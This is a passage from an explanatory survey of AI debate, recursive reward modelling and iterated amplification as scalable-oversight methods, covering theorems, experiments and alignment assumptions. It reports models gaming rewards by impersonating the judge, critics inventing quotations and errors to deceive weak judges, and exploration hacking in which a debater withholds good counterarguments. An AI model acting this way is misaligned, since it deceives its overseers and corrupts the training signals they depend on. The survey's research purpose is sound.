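| 50 of 99 studies, majority needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| 99 of 99 studies, all needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels produce 970,299 final questions. In the last row, checking all of them would take less work than random checks. Random checks save work only if ρ is well below the number of sub-claims.

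### How strong the guarantees are

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee. At equilibrium, the author answers all but a small share of questions correctly, but the theorem doesn't identify which answers are wrong. This gives limited reassurance to a developer who cares about one particular answer, such as whether the job-training programme works. Li and colleagues' guarantee is worst-case, so the chances in the table apply to every false claim.

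The average-case theorem also has strict conditions. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, it guarantees that the author is right more than 95% of the time only if the author has stable arguments on all but one in 25,600 questions. The author must also be able to answer all the sub-claims equally often. These conditions are necessary for the proof, but training might succeed under weaker ones.

Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the author commits to a strategy first. The critic's best estimates depend on that strategy, so the critic has to adapt whenever training changes the author. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the author.

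In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic can use the same sampling rule whatever the author does. They call honest play a dominant strategy for both sides. For the critic, this is slightly overstated in a single run, because a critic that knew which answer was wrong could do better by always picking it. But the sampling rule guarantees a minimum chance of success without that knowledge, and if the aggregation rule is simple, a short program could do the sampling without training.

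Prover-estimator debate can also split a claim into only a few sub-claims. The critic has to give a probability for every combination of answers, and the bound on its computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. Both papers use a majority of studies as an example, but only Li and colleagues' protocol could realistically handle 99 studies.

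Both theorems assume a judge who makes no mistakes. If a real judge erred at random on 1% of final questions, an honest author would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time, so one loss couldn't prove a claim false. One remedy would be to ask several people before counting a loss.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that, under one important assumption, their protocol is close to the best possible. Suppose an honest critic and an honest judge work as one team, can see every sub-claim in advance, and can ask m questions about how a person would judge the final sub-claims. An opponent can reverse the main conclusion by changing a set of final answers where the team is least likely to look. The team then notices the change with probability at most m/ρ^d.

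To be right 95% of the time in either case, the team needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With three rounds, this is about 58 for ρ = 4 and 112,500 for ρ = 50. The protocol needs three to four times as many, and this ratio doesn't change with the depth of the debate.

The count includes the critic's own estimates of how a person would judge. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, because although the judge checks only one step, the critic may first have to check the whole written argument. The theorem also assumes that the final questions are all different. If all 99 sub-claims reduced to the same question, one answer would settle them.

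The important assumption is that human judgement is a black box. The debaters can ask how a person would judge something but can't inspect the process that produces the answer. All earlier theoretical work on debate also made this assumption. For ordinary algorithms, complexity theorists have much more powerful protocols that use the algorithm's code. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption somehow.

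### Doing without the second debater

If a short program can play the critic, a second AI model may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal capability doesn't apply well to doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater can beat a far more powerful one. But the objection to relying on a truthful debater is reasonable, and it leads them to single-prover interactive proofs, in which one untrusted model has to convince a judge.

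A theorem from 1992 established that one prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The theorem applies to problems with an exact mathematical definition, but not to problems that depend on a black box such as human judgement. If the answer depends on many unpredictable judgements all being right, the judge has to check every one.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. One of their protocols works roughly like this:

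1. The model carries out the whole computation, and lists every question about human judgement with its answer.
2. It commits to the list with a cryptographic code that prevents it from changing any entry later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows such a list and that the result follows from it.
4. The judge picks entries at random and checks them.

A result can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong. If ε is 5%, checking 60 entries gives at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The guarantee holds only against a model that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have versions that hold against a model with unlimited computing power, but the judge has to do more work.

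The limits on debate still apply here. Take the three-level argument in which 66 of 99 studies support each true claim. Changing 17 answers at each level is enough to reverse the conclusion. That changes 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 final answers, or about 0.5%, so the judge would have to check about 590 of them for a 95% chance of finding an error. Li and colleagues' critic needs only about 190 runs, because it checks only the studies that the author relied on.

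The single model also has to complete the whole computation and fix its structure in advance, while debaters can split claims as they go. But with a single model, developers don't have to train a second one or worry that the two will cooperate.

Chen and colleagues' other approach replaces robustness with the requirement that the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that two different ones disagree almost everywhere. The judge makes only one random check, which will almost certainly expose a false set of answers. Computer scientists can encode a database this way, but nobody has suggested that human judgement has such a simple structure. Chen and colleagues regard the result as a first step towards protocols for judgements that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

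### Which true claims debate rejects

An author loses if their claim is true but they have no stable argument for it. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic objects that the argument is too sensitive. In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives low probabilities that the author can't gain by challenging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, because the guarantee against false claims holds without it.

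Developers can accept more true claims by raising the limit on ρ, but this steeply increases the number of runs. However, the debater that writes the argument needs only one stable argument, and training should reward it for finding one if one exists.

Mathematical proofs fare badly under this condition. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every one must be right, ρ is 1,000. The author could divide the proof into halves, then quarters and so on, so that ρ is only 2 in each round. But reaching single steps takes ten rounds, and 2^10 is 1,024, so the critic still has to do about as much work as checking the whole proof. Legal contracts can have the same problem. They are the main example in the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, which notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

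Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They expect low values of ρ in empirical science and legal argument, where many separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion. They also think it reasonable to distrust an argument that combines many imprecise human judgements and fails if any one is wrong.

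Much empirical work mixes the two. The job-training report might draw on many sources of evidence about earnings, but one line of code that selects the wrong people could still make its conclusion wrong. Adding evidence can sometimes make such an argument more stable. If a programmer supplies many tests, the critic can doubt any one of them and still believe that the code works. The research agent could estimate the effect in five independent ways and claim that most of the estimates are right. If all five agree, three would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 5/3, or about 1.7.

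Extra evidence helps only if the author knows whether each piece is correct. In a comment on the protocol, Irving explained why the theorem requires this. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem in a redundant form with plenty of independent evidence, which would make almost any argument stable, but the model might be unable to answer the new sub-claims.

The aggregation rule also has to be right. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify the rule, and give the example that a claim is true if most published papers are correct and support it. Suppose journals had published only the studies that found an effect. All 66 studies might be careful and accurately reported, so the critic would find no false sub-claim, but the conclusion could still be wrong.

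### How much this changes the outlook for debate

Researchers disagree about how much prover-estimator debate achieved. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading because it refers to "avoiding" obfuscation.

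Another commenter asked why, since it seemed a significant improvement if obfuscation now only causes debate to reject some true claims. The commenter wondered whether her concern was instead that the theorem proves only that a good critic exists, which may not matter much in practice.

In the 2020 account by Barnes and Christiano, a judge had to choose between accepting obfuscated arguments and rejecting long honest ones. Prover-estimator debate rejects the obfuscated arguments, along with honest ones that are just as fragile. The physics debates suggest that this could be a serious loss, because even the honest arguments in them depended on many claims at once. Debate would be safe but of little use if most difficult questions have only arguments like these.

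So the value of these protocols depends on how many important questions have stable arguments whose parts a model can answer. The theorems don't establish how many do. In the same discussion, Irving wrote that he hoped for more debate experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

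## Do weaker judges decide better with debate in experiments?

Most experiments on debate measure whether a judge answers more questions correctly after reading a debate. The researchers choose questions with known answers so that they can mark the verdicts, and they pick a judge who would struggle to answer the questions alone. Two copies of a stronger model then argue for different answers.

### What the judge lacks, and what debate has to beat

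In some experiments the judge has an information gap. For example, the judge answers questions about a short story without seeing it, while the debaters quote from it. In others the judge has a skill gap: it sees everything but is worse than the debaters at solving the problem. Both can occur in the job-training example. If the judge hasn't seen the run log, the critic can close the gap by quoting the line where the 200 tests begin. If the judge has read the log but doesn't know why running 200 tests matters, a quotation won't be enough.

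Researchers compare debate with simpler arrangements. In one, the judge works alone. In another, called consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge can usually question it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that people often use models this way. But in the usual experiment, researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time.

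This version of consultancy is easy to beat. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whichever answer it defends, is right only 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). In open consultancy, the model picks the answer it defends. If it picks the right one 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 75% of the time. In double consultancy, two models argue for different answers without responding to each other. Comparing this with debate shows whether the exchange adds anything to hearing both sides.

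By 2024, debate had helped judges mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired student debaters from New York University to argue over questions about a story, and judges who hadn't read it did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same with language models as debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, and less accurate as consultants got stronger. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael cautioned that the model judge in that study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, and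 its accuracy still rose as the debaters improved. But on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at the skill gap. A strong model proposed a solution to a problem, and a critic (the same model in another role) said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. Under consultancy, the first model defended its own solution and there was no critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids.

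The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
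| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Of the five changes, only the gains for the first three pairs are statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's view. Since both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't separate their effects.

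A judge who guesses at random can get a better F1 score just by guessing differently, as one reader objected in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the study. If half the solutions are correct, such a judge gets a macro-F1 of about 40 by saying "correct" 90% of the time and 50 by saying it half the time. However, the error rates suggest a real improvement. For the three pairs that gained, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before, whereas judges who had only become more suspicious would also have rejected more correct ones.

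Accepting fewer wrong solutions should make the verdicts more useful for training, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on them. The back-and-forth of debate added almost nothing. For the pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict after reading only the critic's first statement as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

Another commenter said that this didn't sound like adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed. The critic was free to endorse the solution, and nobody had rewarded it for winning. So the study is good evidence that a sincere second opinion can help a weaker judge, much as in the critique experiments from recursive reward modelling, but it provides little evidence about debaters who are trying to win.

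### Debaters trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model, rather than a person, gives the feedback.) A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. In the debate version, the model in training also acted as a critic. If six of the eight votes accepted a solution, for example, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

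Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments it added to its solutions. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed near its starting level for much longer, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

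Debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of accuracy during training more important than the gain in its peak. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so doesn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on keeping the critic brief. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training without such restrictions will by default produce models that exploit the judge. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. That experiment used less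 capable models and easier problems, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

Training also overrode the critic's instructions. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and under another, to make the strongest case against them. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt. This limits what we can infer from Elasky and colleagues' results, because their judges could learn something from whether the critic agreed. If a critic always objects, the judge has to work out whether each objection is valid.

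Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily deceived. Letting the author reply made the judge more reliable and the author more accurate, although the author's replies also began to include capital letters and accusations. So replies can be useful in training with a very weak judge, even though they made no difference to the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

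Researchers can imitate training with less compute by having a debater write several statements and submit the one most likely to win. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that in some cases debaters could exploit the judge by choosing from just ten statements. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of that work, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic to win added little.

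### Letting the models settle it between themselves

If both models are sincere, making each defend a fixed answer may be wasteful. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement resolution, in which two models look for the point that causes their disagreement and either can adopt the other's answer in each round. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

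Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 cases from expert-level multiple-choice tests, using two pairs of models. In every case, one model had initially given the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
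| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Since one of the two models was always right, a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%. So on average, the debates didn't help these judges decide which model to believe. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of test, judge and model pair, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. However, a judge who always took the stronger model's answer would have scored 64.6%.

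The judges also had little effect on the result, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models agreed on the correct answer. This may explain why the benefit depended on the judge, since a weak judge loses little by deferring to the models but a stronger one can benefit from hearing both sides. For one pair of models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but was about 3 points worse with stronger ones.

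Jiang and colleagues assume the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. But disagreement resolution seems to have an additional weakness, because if both models give the same false answer, neither argues against it, and these judges almost never rejected an agreed answer.

### Judges who already have an opinion

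A judge may believe the wrong answer before the debate begins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

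People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). In a separate group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, which could easily be chance. The study includes 507 human decisions, but judging by the percentages, the main debate group had only 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after.

People changed their minds towards the truth more often than away from it. But they started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made them unsure enough to guess. That would explain just over half of the gain. With 92 people, the margin of error on their final accuracy of 57.6% is about 10 points, so the result doesn't show that they ended up better than chance.

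The model judges were more accurate than people, but debate didn't reliably improve them. These are the results for people and for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
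| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of the models probably knew the relevant facts from their training data, so debate could add little.

To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but had no significant effect on the accuracy of three other commercial models. The researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been staying in its role rather than failing to follow the argument.

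In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a different prior belief, that the AI is usually right. They gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them talked to the model freely, while the others first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right 75% of the time, a loss of 3 percentage points on the questions it gets right would cancel a gain of 9 points on those it gets wrong.

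In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Debate experiments usually avoid this problem by not telling the judge which answer the model would give if asked directly. In practice, a judge will often know or guess that answer, for example because the research agent's report gives its conclusion on the first page.

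Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, people who asked the model more than one thing were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy becomes less useful as models come to know more than the judge about almost everything.

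### Can model judges stand in for people?

Kenton and colleagues expect that developers may use one generation of models to judge the next. If so, experiments with model judges test the arrangement developers would use.

Experiments with model judges are much weaker evidence about human judges. Debate improved people's accuracy on Carro and colleagues' questions but lowered Gemma's by 25 points, and even among the larger models, accuracy didn't always change in the same direction. Models and people also have different weaknesses. A person would probably notice if a mathematical solution contained comments written as if by the judge, but people may get tired or trust a model because of its reputation. Zhang and colleagues' theory includes a term for human checking errors, but they say their simulations can't estimate it because no people took part.

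Several copies of a model are not a good substitute for a group of people either. In Carro and colleagues' study, panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers less often (18.7%) than they corrected wrong ones (25.8%).

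Human groups did somewhat better when the researchers combined their votes, weighted by confidence. The combined votes were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges. Discussion after the debate did not help. There were few human groups, so the 4-point difference is uncertain, but it seems better to have several judges vote independently than to have them try to reach consensus.

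### Why short questions say little about obfuscated or dishonest arguments

A question usually has a known answer because somebody found a practical way to settle it. If a program is wrong, it fails on some input, which the critic can show to the judge. If a puzzle solver has inferred the wrong rule, that rule may fail on one of the example grids. Neither debater can find a concrete failure like these in an obfuscated argument. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their form of debate. That also means their results can't show whether debate would overcome it.

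The debates are also short. Each debater in Carro and colleagues' study wrote at most 300 words, and the critic in Kenton and colleagues' study wrote at most 150. A dishonest debater therefore has little room to spread an argument over many uncertain claims, as dishonest debaters did in OpenAI's physics debates.

The theorems also describe a different game, in which the debaters narrow one disputed claim down to a small question, whereas in most experiments the judge reads the whole debate. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, this makes the process less brittle, but some questions then take an extreme amount of work to resolve and others are perhaps impossible, and these may well be the questions for which people need debate most.

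Experiments that tell a model to defend a false answer also don't show how well a misaligned model would do it. Developers train models to be truthful, so a model may argue badly for something it recognises as false. Carro and colleagues had to make each debater keep to a consistent position, because otherwise the two might have ended up saying the same thing in different words. Khan and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. But those debaters could refer to a text that settled the question, and they hadn't spent months looking for arguments that nobody could refute.

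Kenton and colleagues came closer by instructing the author to give wrong answers and then training it to win. The author soon ignored the instruction, because correct solutions earned more reward, and it reached about the same accuracy as usual. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily abandon a prompted instruction that lowers its reward, whereas a model with a misleading goal of its own might answer correctly during training and still keep the goal.

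## Must the helper models be aligned?

Task decomposition and recursive reward modelling need helpers that do their jobs honestly, or a separate way to check them. Debate can work with dishonest models if each tries to beat the other. Researchers disagree about whether developers can count on models to compete in this way, and the answer depends partly on how much harm a single error can do.

### Answers that the judge takes as given

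In task decomposition, the judge normally accepts each sub-answer. A false answer about the run log may not contradict the other sub-answers, so the judge must either trust each helper or check its answer another way.

Iterated amplification has to preserve alignment through two steps in each of many rounds. First, a person working with aligned copies of the model must give answers as trustworthy as the copies' own. Then the next model must learn from those answers to be trustworthy, rather than just to sound like them.

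A person can catch some lies by asking another question. For example, the judge could ask a different copy to list every p-value in the log, then compare the length of that list with the reported number of tests. Irving and colleagues say amplification's central assumption about people is that lying must be harder than questioning a lie. They suggest training a model to ask the questions and rewarding it for exposing inconsistencies. Task decomposition would then rely less on the helpers' honesty and more on competition between them, as debate does.

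### The induction argument for recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues suggest that one could argue for the alignment of the whole series of agents, A1, A2 and so on, in the way that mathematicians prove statements about natural numbers by induction:

1. A1 is aligned, because people judged its work directly.
2. If agent A(k−1) is aligned, then agent A(k) is aligned.

If both statements are true, A1 makes A2 aligned, A2 makes A3 aligned, and so on. Leike and colleagues say this holds only if reward modelling produces aligned agents and errors do not build up without limit from one agent to the next.

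The argument has a separate premise at each stage of training, and any of them can fail.

| Stage | Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People train A1 | Good behaviour on work that people check carries over to work they don't check | A1 quotes short logs accurately but guesses when a log is long |
| A(k−1) helps to judge A(k) | An honest helper is also good enough for the judge to reach the right verdict | The helper reads the code honestly but misses a line that drops people who left the programme early |
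| A reward model learns from the verdicts | Its scores remain accurate on new kinds of work | It gives high scores to any report with a long list of robustness checks |
| A(k) trains on the scores | The agent comes to want what the judge wanted | The agent learns to satisfy reviewers, whether or not its report is true |

As the next agent improves, the helper also has to assess work unlike anything it saw in training. Leike and colleagues therefore think it may be better in practice to train all the agents together.

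It is unclear whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent's error rate is 1 percentage point plus some multiple of its helper's error rate. If the multiple is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 2%. If it is 1, the eighth agent has an error rate of 8%, and if it is 1.5, about 49%. Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents at each level, or training agents to look for and counteract mistakes, either of which might lower the multiple. The experiments with critics covered too few levels to estimate it.

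This calculation assumes that errors are accidental. A helper that misled the judge on purpose could make very few errors and place them where they change the verdict.

### A good reward and a model that pursues it

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates two questions about training. Outer alignment is whether we would be happy with a model that tried to maximise the reward. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that tries to maximise it.

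Suppose a developer rewards a reviewer for every true and important objection to a research report. This is a good reward, but at least three kinds of model could earn it:

- a model that tries to find true and important objections
- a model that tries to write whatever the person scoring it will accept
- a model with some unrelated goal that writes good reviews so that the developer will keep using it

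As long as the person can recognise a good objection, all three may write the same reviews and get the same scores, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one training has produced. Their reviews differ when the person can no longer judge the objections, which is when that person most needs an honest reviewer.

Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward exists in principle whenever good behaviour is possible. One could reward an agent if and only if everything it has done so far is acceptable, and any agent that maximized this reward would behave acceptably. But a real agent may not maximize it. They call the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it seems to pursue the reward-result gap.

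The problem may not appear until after training. A capable model may learn its own version of its reward, in a form developers can't easily inspect, and pursue it on new tasks. *What is inner alignment?* calls such a model misaligned if what it has learned to pursue differs from what its developers want on those tasks.

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) considers inner and outer alignment useful as intuitions but too vague for dividing up research. His example is how a model generalises from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't. One could call this a problem of finding the right reward (outer alignment) or of getting the model to pursue it (inner alignment), and scalable oversight has to deal with it either way.

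### What perfect training would produce

To compare the methods, Hubinger asks what each would produce in the limit, with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time.

In iterated amplification, the model learns to imitate a person who consults the model. If the imitation were perfect, one could replace the model in that description with a person who consults the model, and keep repeating the substitution. The result is an enormous tree of people who answer one another's questions, which researchers call HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The people in the tree might make mistakes or follow a bad procedure, but developers can choose and instruct them.

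In recursive reward modelling, a model learns to get high scores from a person who consults another model, which learned to get high scores from a person who consulted a third. There is a trained model at every level, however far the description is expanded. Hubinger finds it hard to predict what a tree of such models would do, because they are extremely good at getting high scores and some might be deceptive. If the models also learned to pursue the final result, rather than just their own scores, they might compete for influence over it.

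The judge's instructions alone therefore can't make the reward correct. The score for the research agent, A3, is accurate only if its reviewer, A2, tries to give the judge a true account. So outer alignment at one level depends on inner alignment at the level below. Even if a developer has proved that the judge would score every report correctly with honest help, they still have to establish that the help is honest.

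Iterated amplification has a clearer target, but a real model may not match it. The model is trained on a limited number of examples, and it might behave like the tree of people on those and differently elsewhere. Hubinger therefore adds a step in which a person, with help from the previous version, inspects each new model for signs of deception. Imitation also has a drawback, because models trained on rewards may find ideas that no person in the tree would have had.

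### Opposed rewards in place of trust

Debate gives one model a reason to expose the other's lies only if their rewards are opposed. Suppose each model earned 1 point if the judge found no dishonesty, and nothing otherwise. A critic that discovered the 199 hidden tests would lose a point by mentioning them. In a zero-sum game, it would gain by mentioning them. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but rejected the idea because the judge can't independently tell whether they are. Two models could tell consistent lies and both collect the reward.

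The debaters also have to be able to answer each other. If the debater making a claim is much stronger than its critic, it may tell lies that the critic can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both roles, which gives them equal ability. If speaking first or second is an advantage, the models can debate each question twice and swap places. Irving and colleagues would also let each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which they expect to make deliberate lies trivial to discover. But a critic that discovers a lie this way would still have to convince a judge who can't read activations.

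Finally, training has to bring the models close to an equilibrium, and play near it has to be honest too. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the equilibrium will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead the judge, and they admit this is "far from a solid argument".

One reason for doubt is that a debater who expects to lose may gain by taking risks. Suppose the judge scores each debate from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 is a win. An honest argument would certainly get −0.2, while a misleading one has a 30% chance of getting 0.1 and a 70% chance of getting −0.8. If only winning counts, the misleading argument is better, because it wins 30% of the time and the honest one never does. If the score itself is the reward, the honest argument is better, because the misleading one averages −0.53. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores for this reason, although such scores require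 more information from the judge.

The opponent may also be absent after training. In the original proposal, a trained debater can give its answer without a debate. The answer is then reliable only if the model still behaves as it did when an opponent could expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't designed to solve robustness problems, such as changes in behaviour in new situations, and that developers will need other methods for those. Continuing the debates during use would keep the opponent in place but would take more resources.

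### Strategies that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries.

Suppose that, in the toy game about the research report, the critic has only attacked the prose. The author learns to write careful prose and keeps hiding the subgroup tests, while the critic keeps looking for better objections to the prose. Their scores level off, and training seems to have finished. This isn't an equilibrium, because the critic could win by opening the log, but it has no experience from which it could learn to do so.

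This can happen by accident. A critic that opens the log in one debate out of 1,000 will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 debates, and training can then reinforce the result. A critic that would open it in only one debate out of a million has a 99% chance of never doing so in those 10,000 debates. Leike and colleagues note that too little exploration can prevent even theoretically ideal learning agents from finding the best strategy. Badly chosen training settings and rewards that are too rare can have the same effect.

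A model could also explore too little on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce that strategy. UK AISI gives the example of a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. Such a model is already failing to pursue its reward during training.

UK AISI's argument for the safety of a system trained by debate therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. It sketches several ways to look for such evidence:

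- Let a trusted model write many answers to the same question and submit the best. If this beats the debater, there are good strategies that the debater should have found.
- Freeze one debater and continue training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

None of these was a robust guarantee when UK AISI proposed them in 2025. The test with a frozen debater, for example, works only if the extra training makes its opponent try new strategies. If the opponent is itself avoiding the decisive counterargument, the frozen debater's reward would not change, and both would appear to have passed.

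UK AISI prefers this approach to looking for scheming directly because scheming is hard to define, while the question of whether a model is passing up reward is fairly precise. But more exploration helps only if the reward is sound. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the model explored well enough to start impersonating the judge, and its accuracy fell as a result.

### Is competition enough?

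Defenders of debate say that it only requires capable models that compete. The theorems make assumptions about what the debaters can do, and under those assumptions honesty is a winning strategy, so only the judge, not the debaters, needs to have the goal of finding the truth.

Critics reply that an incentive to win affects only a model that is trying to win. Giving a debater tools to inspect its opponent's internals may enable it to expose deception, but doesn't ensure that it will. If developers knew how to make a model reliably do its best to expose deception, they would already have solved much of the problem that debate is meant to solve. On this view, recursive reward modelling and amplification have the same weakness, and all three methods fail once a helper acts strategically.

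Hubinger identifies a related difficulty with training debaters to expose each other. The debaters would seem to need examples of deceptive models to learn what deception looks like from the inside, but developers are trying to avoid creating such models.

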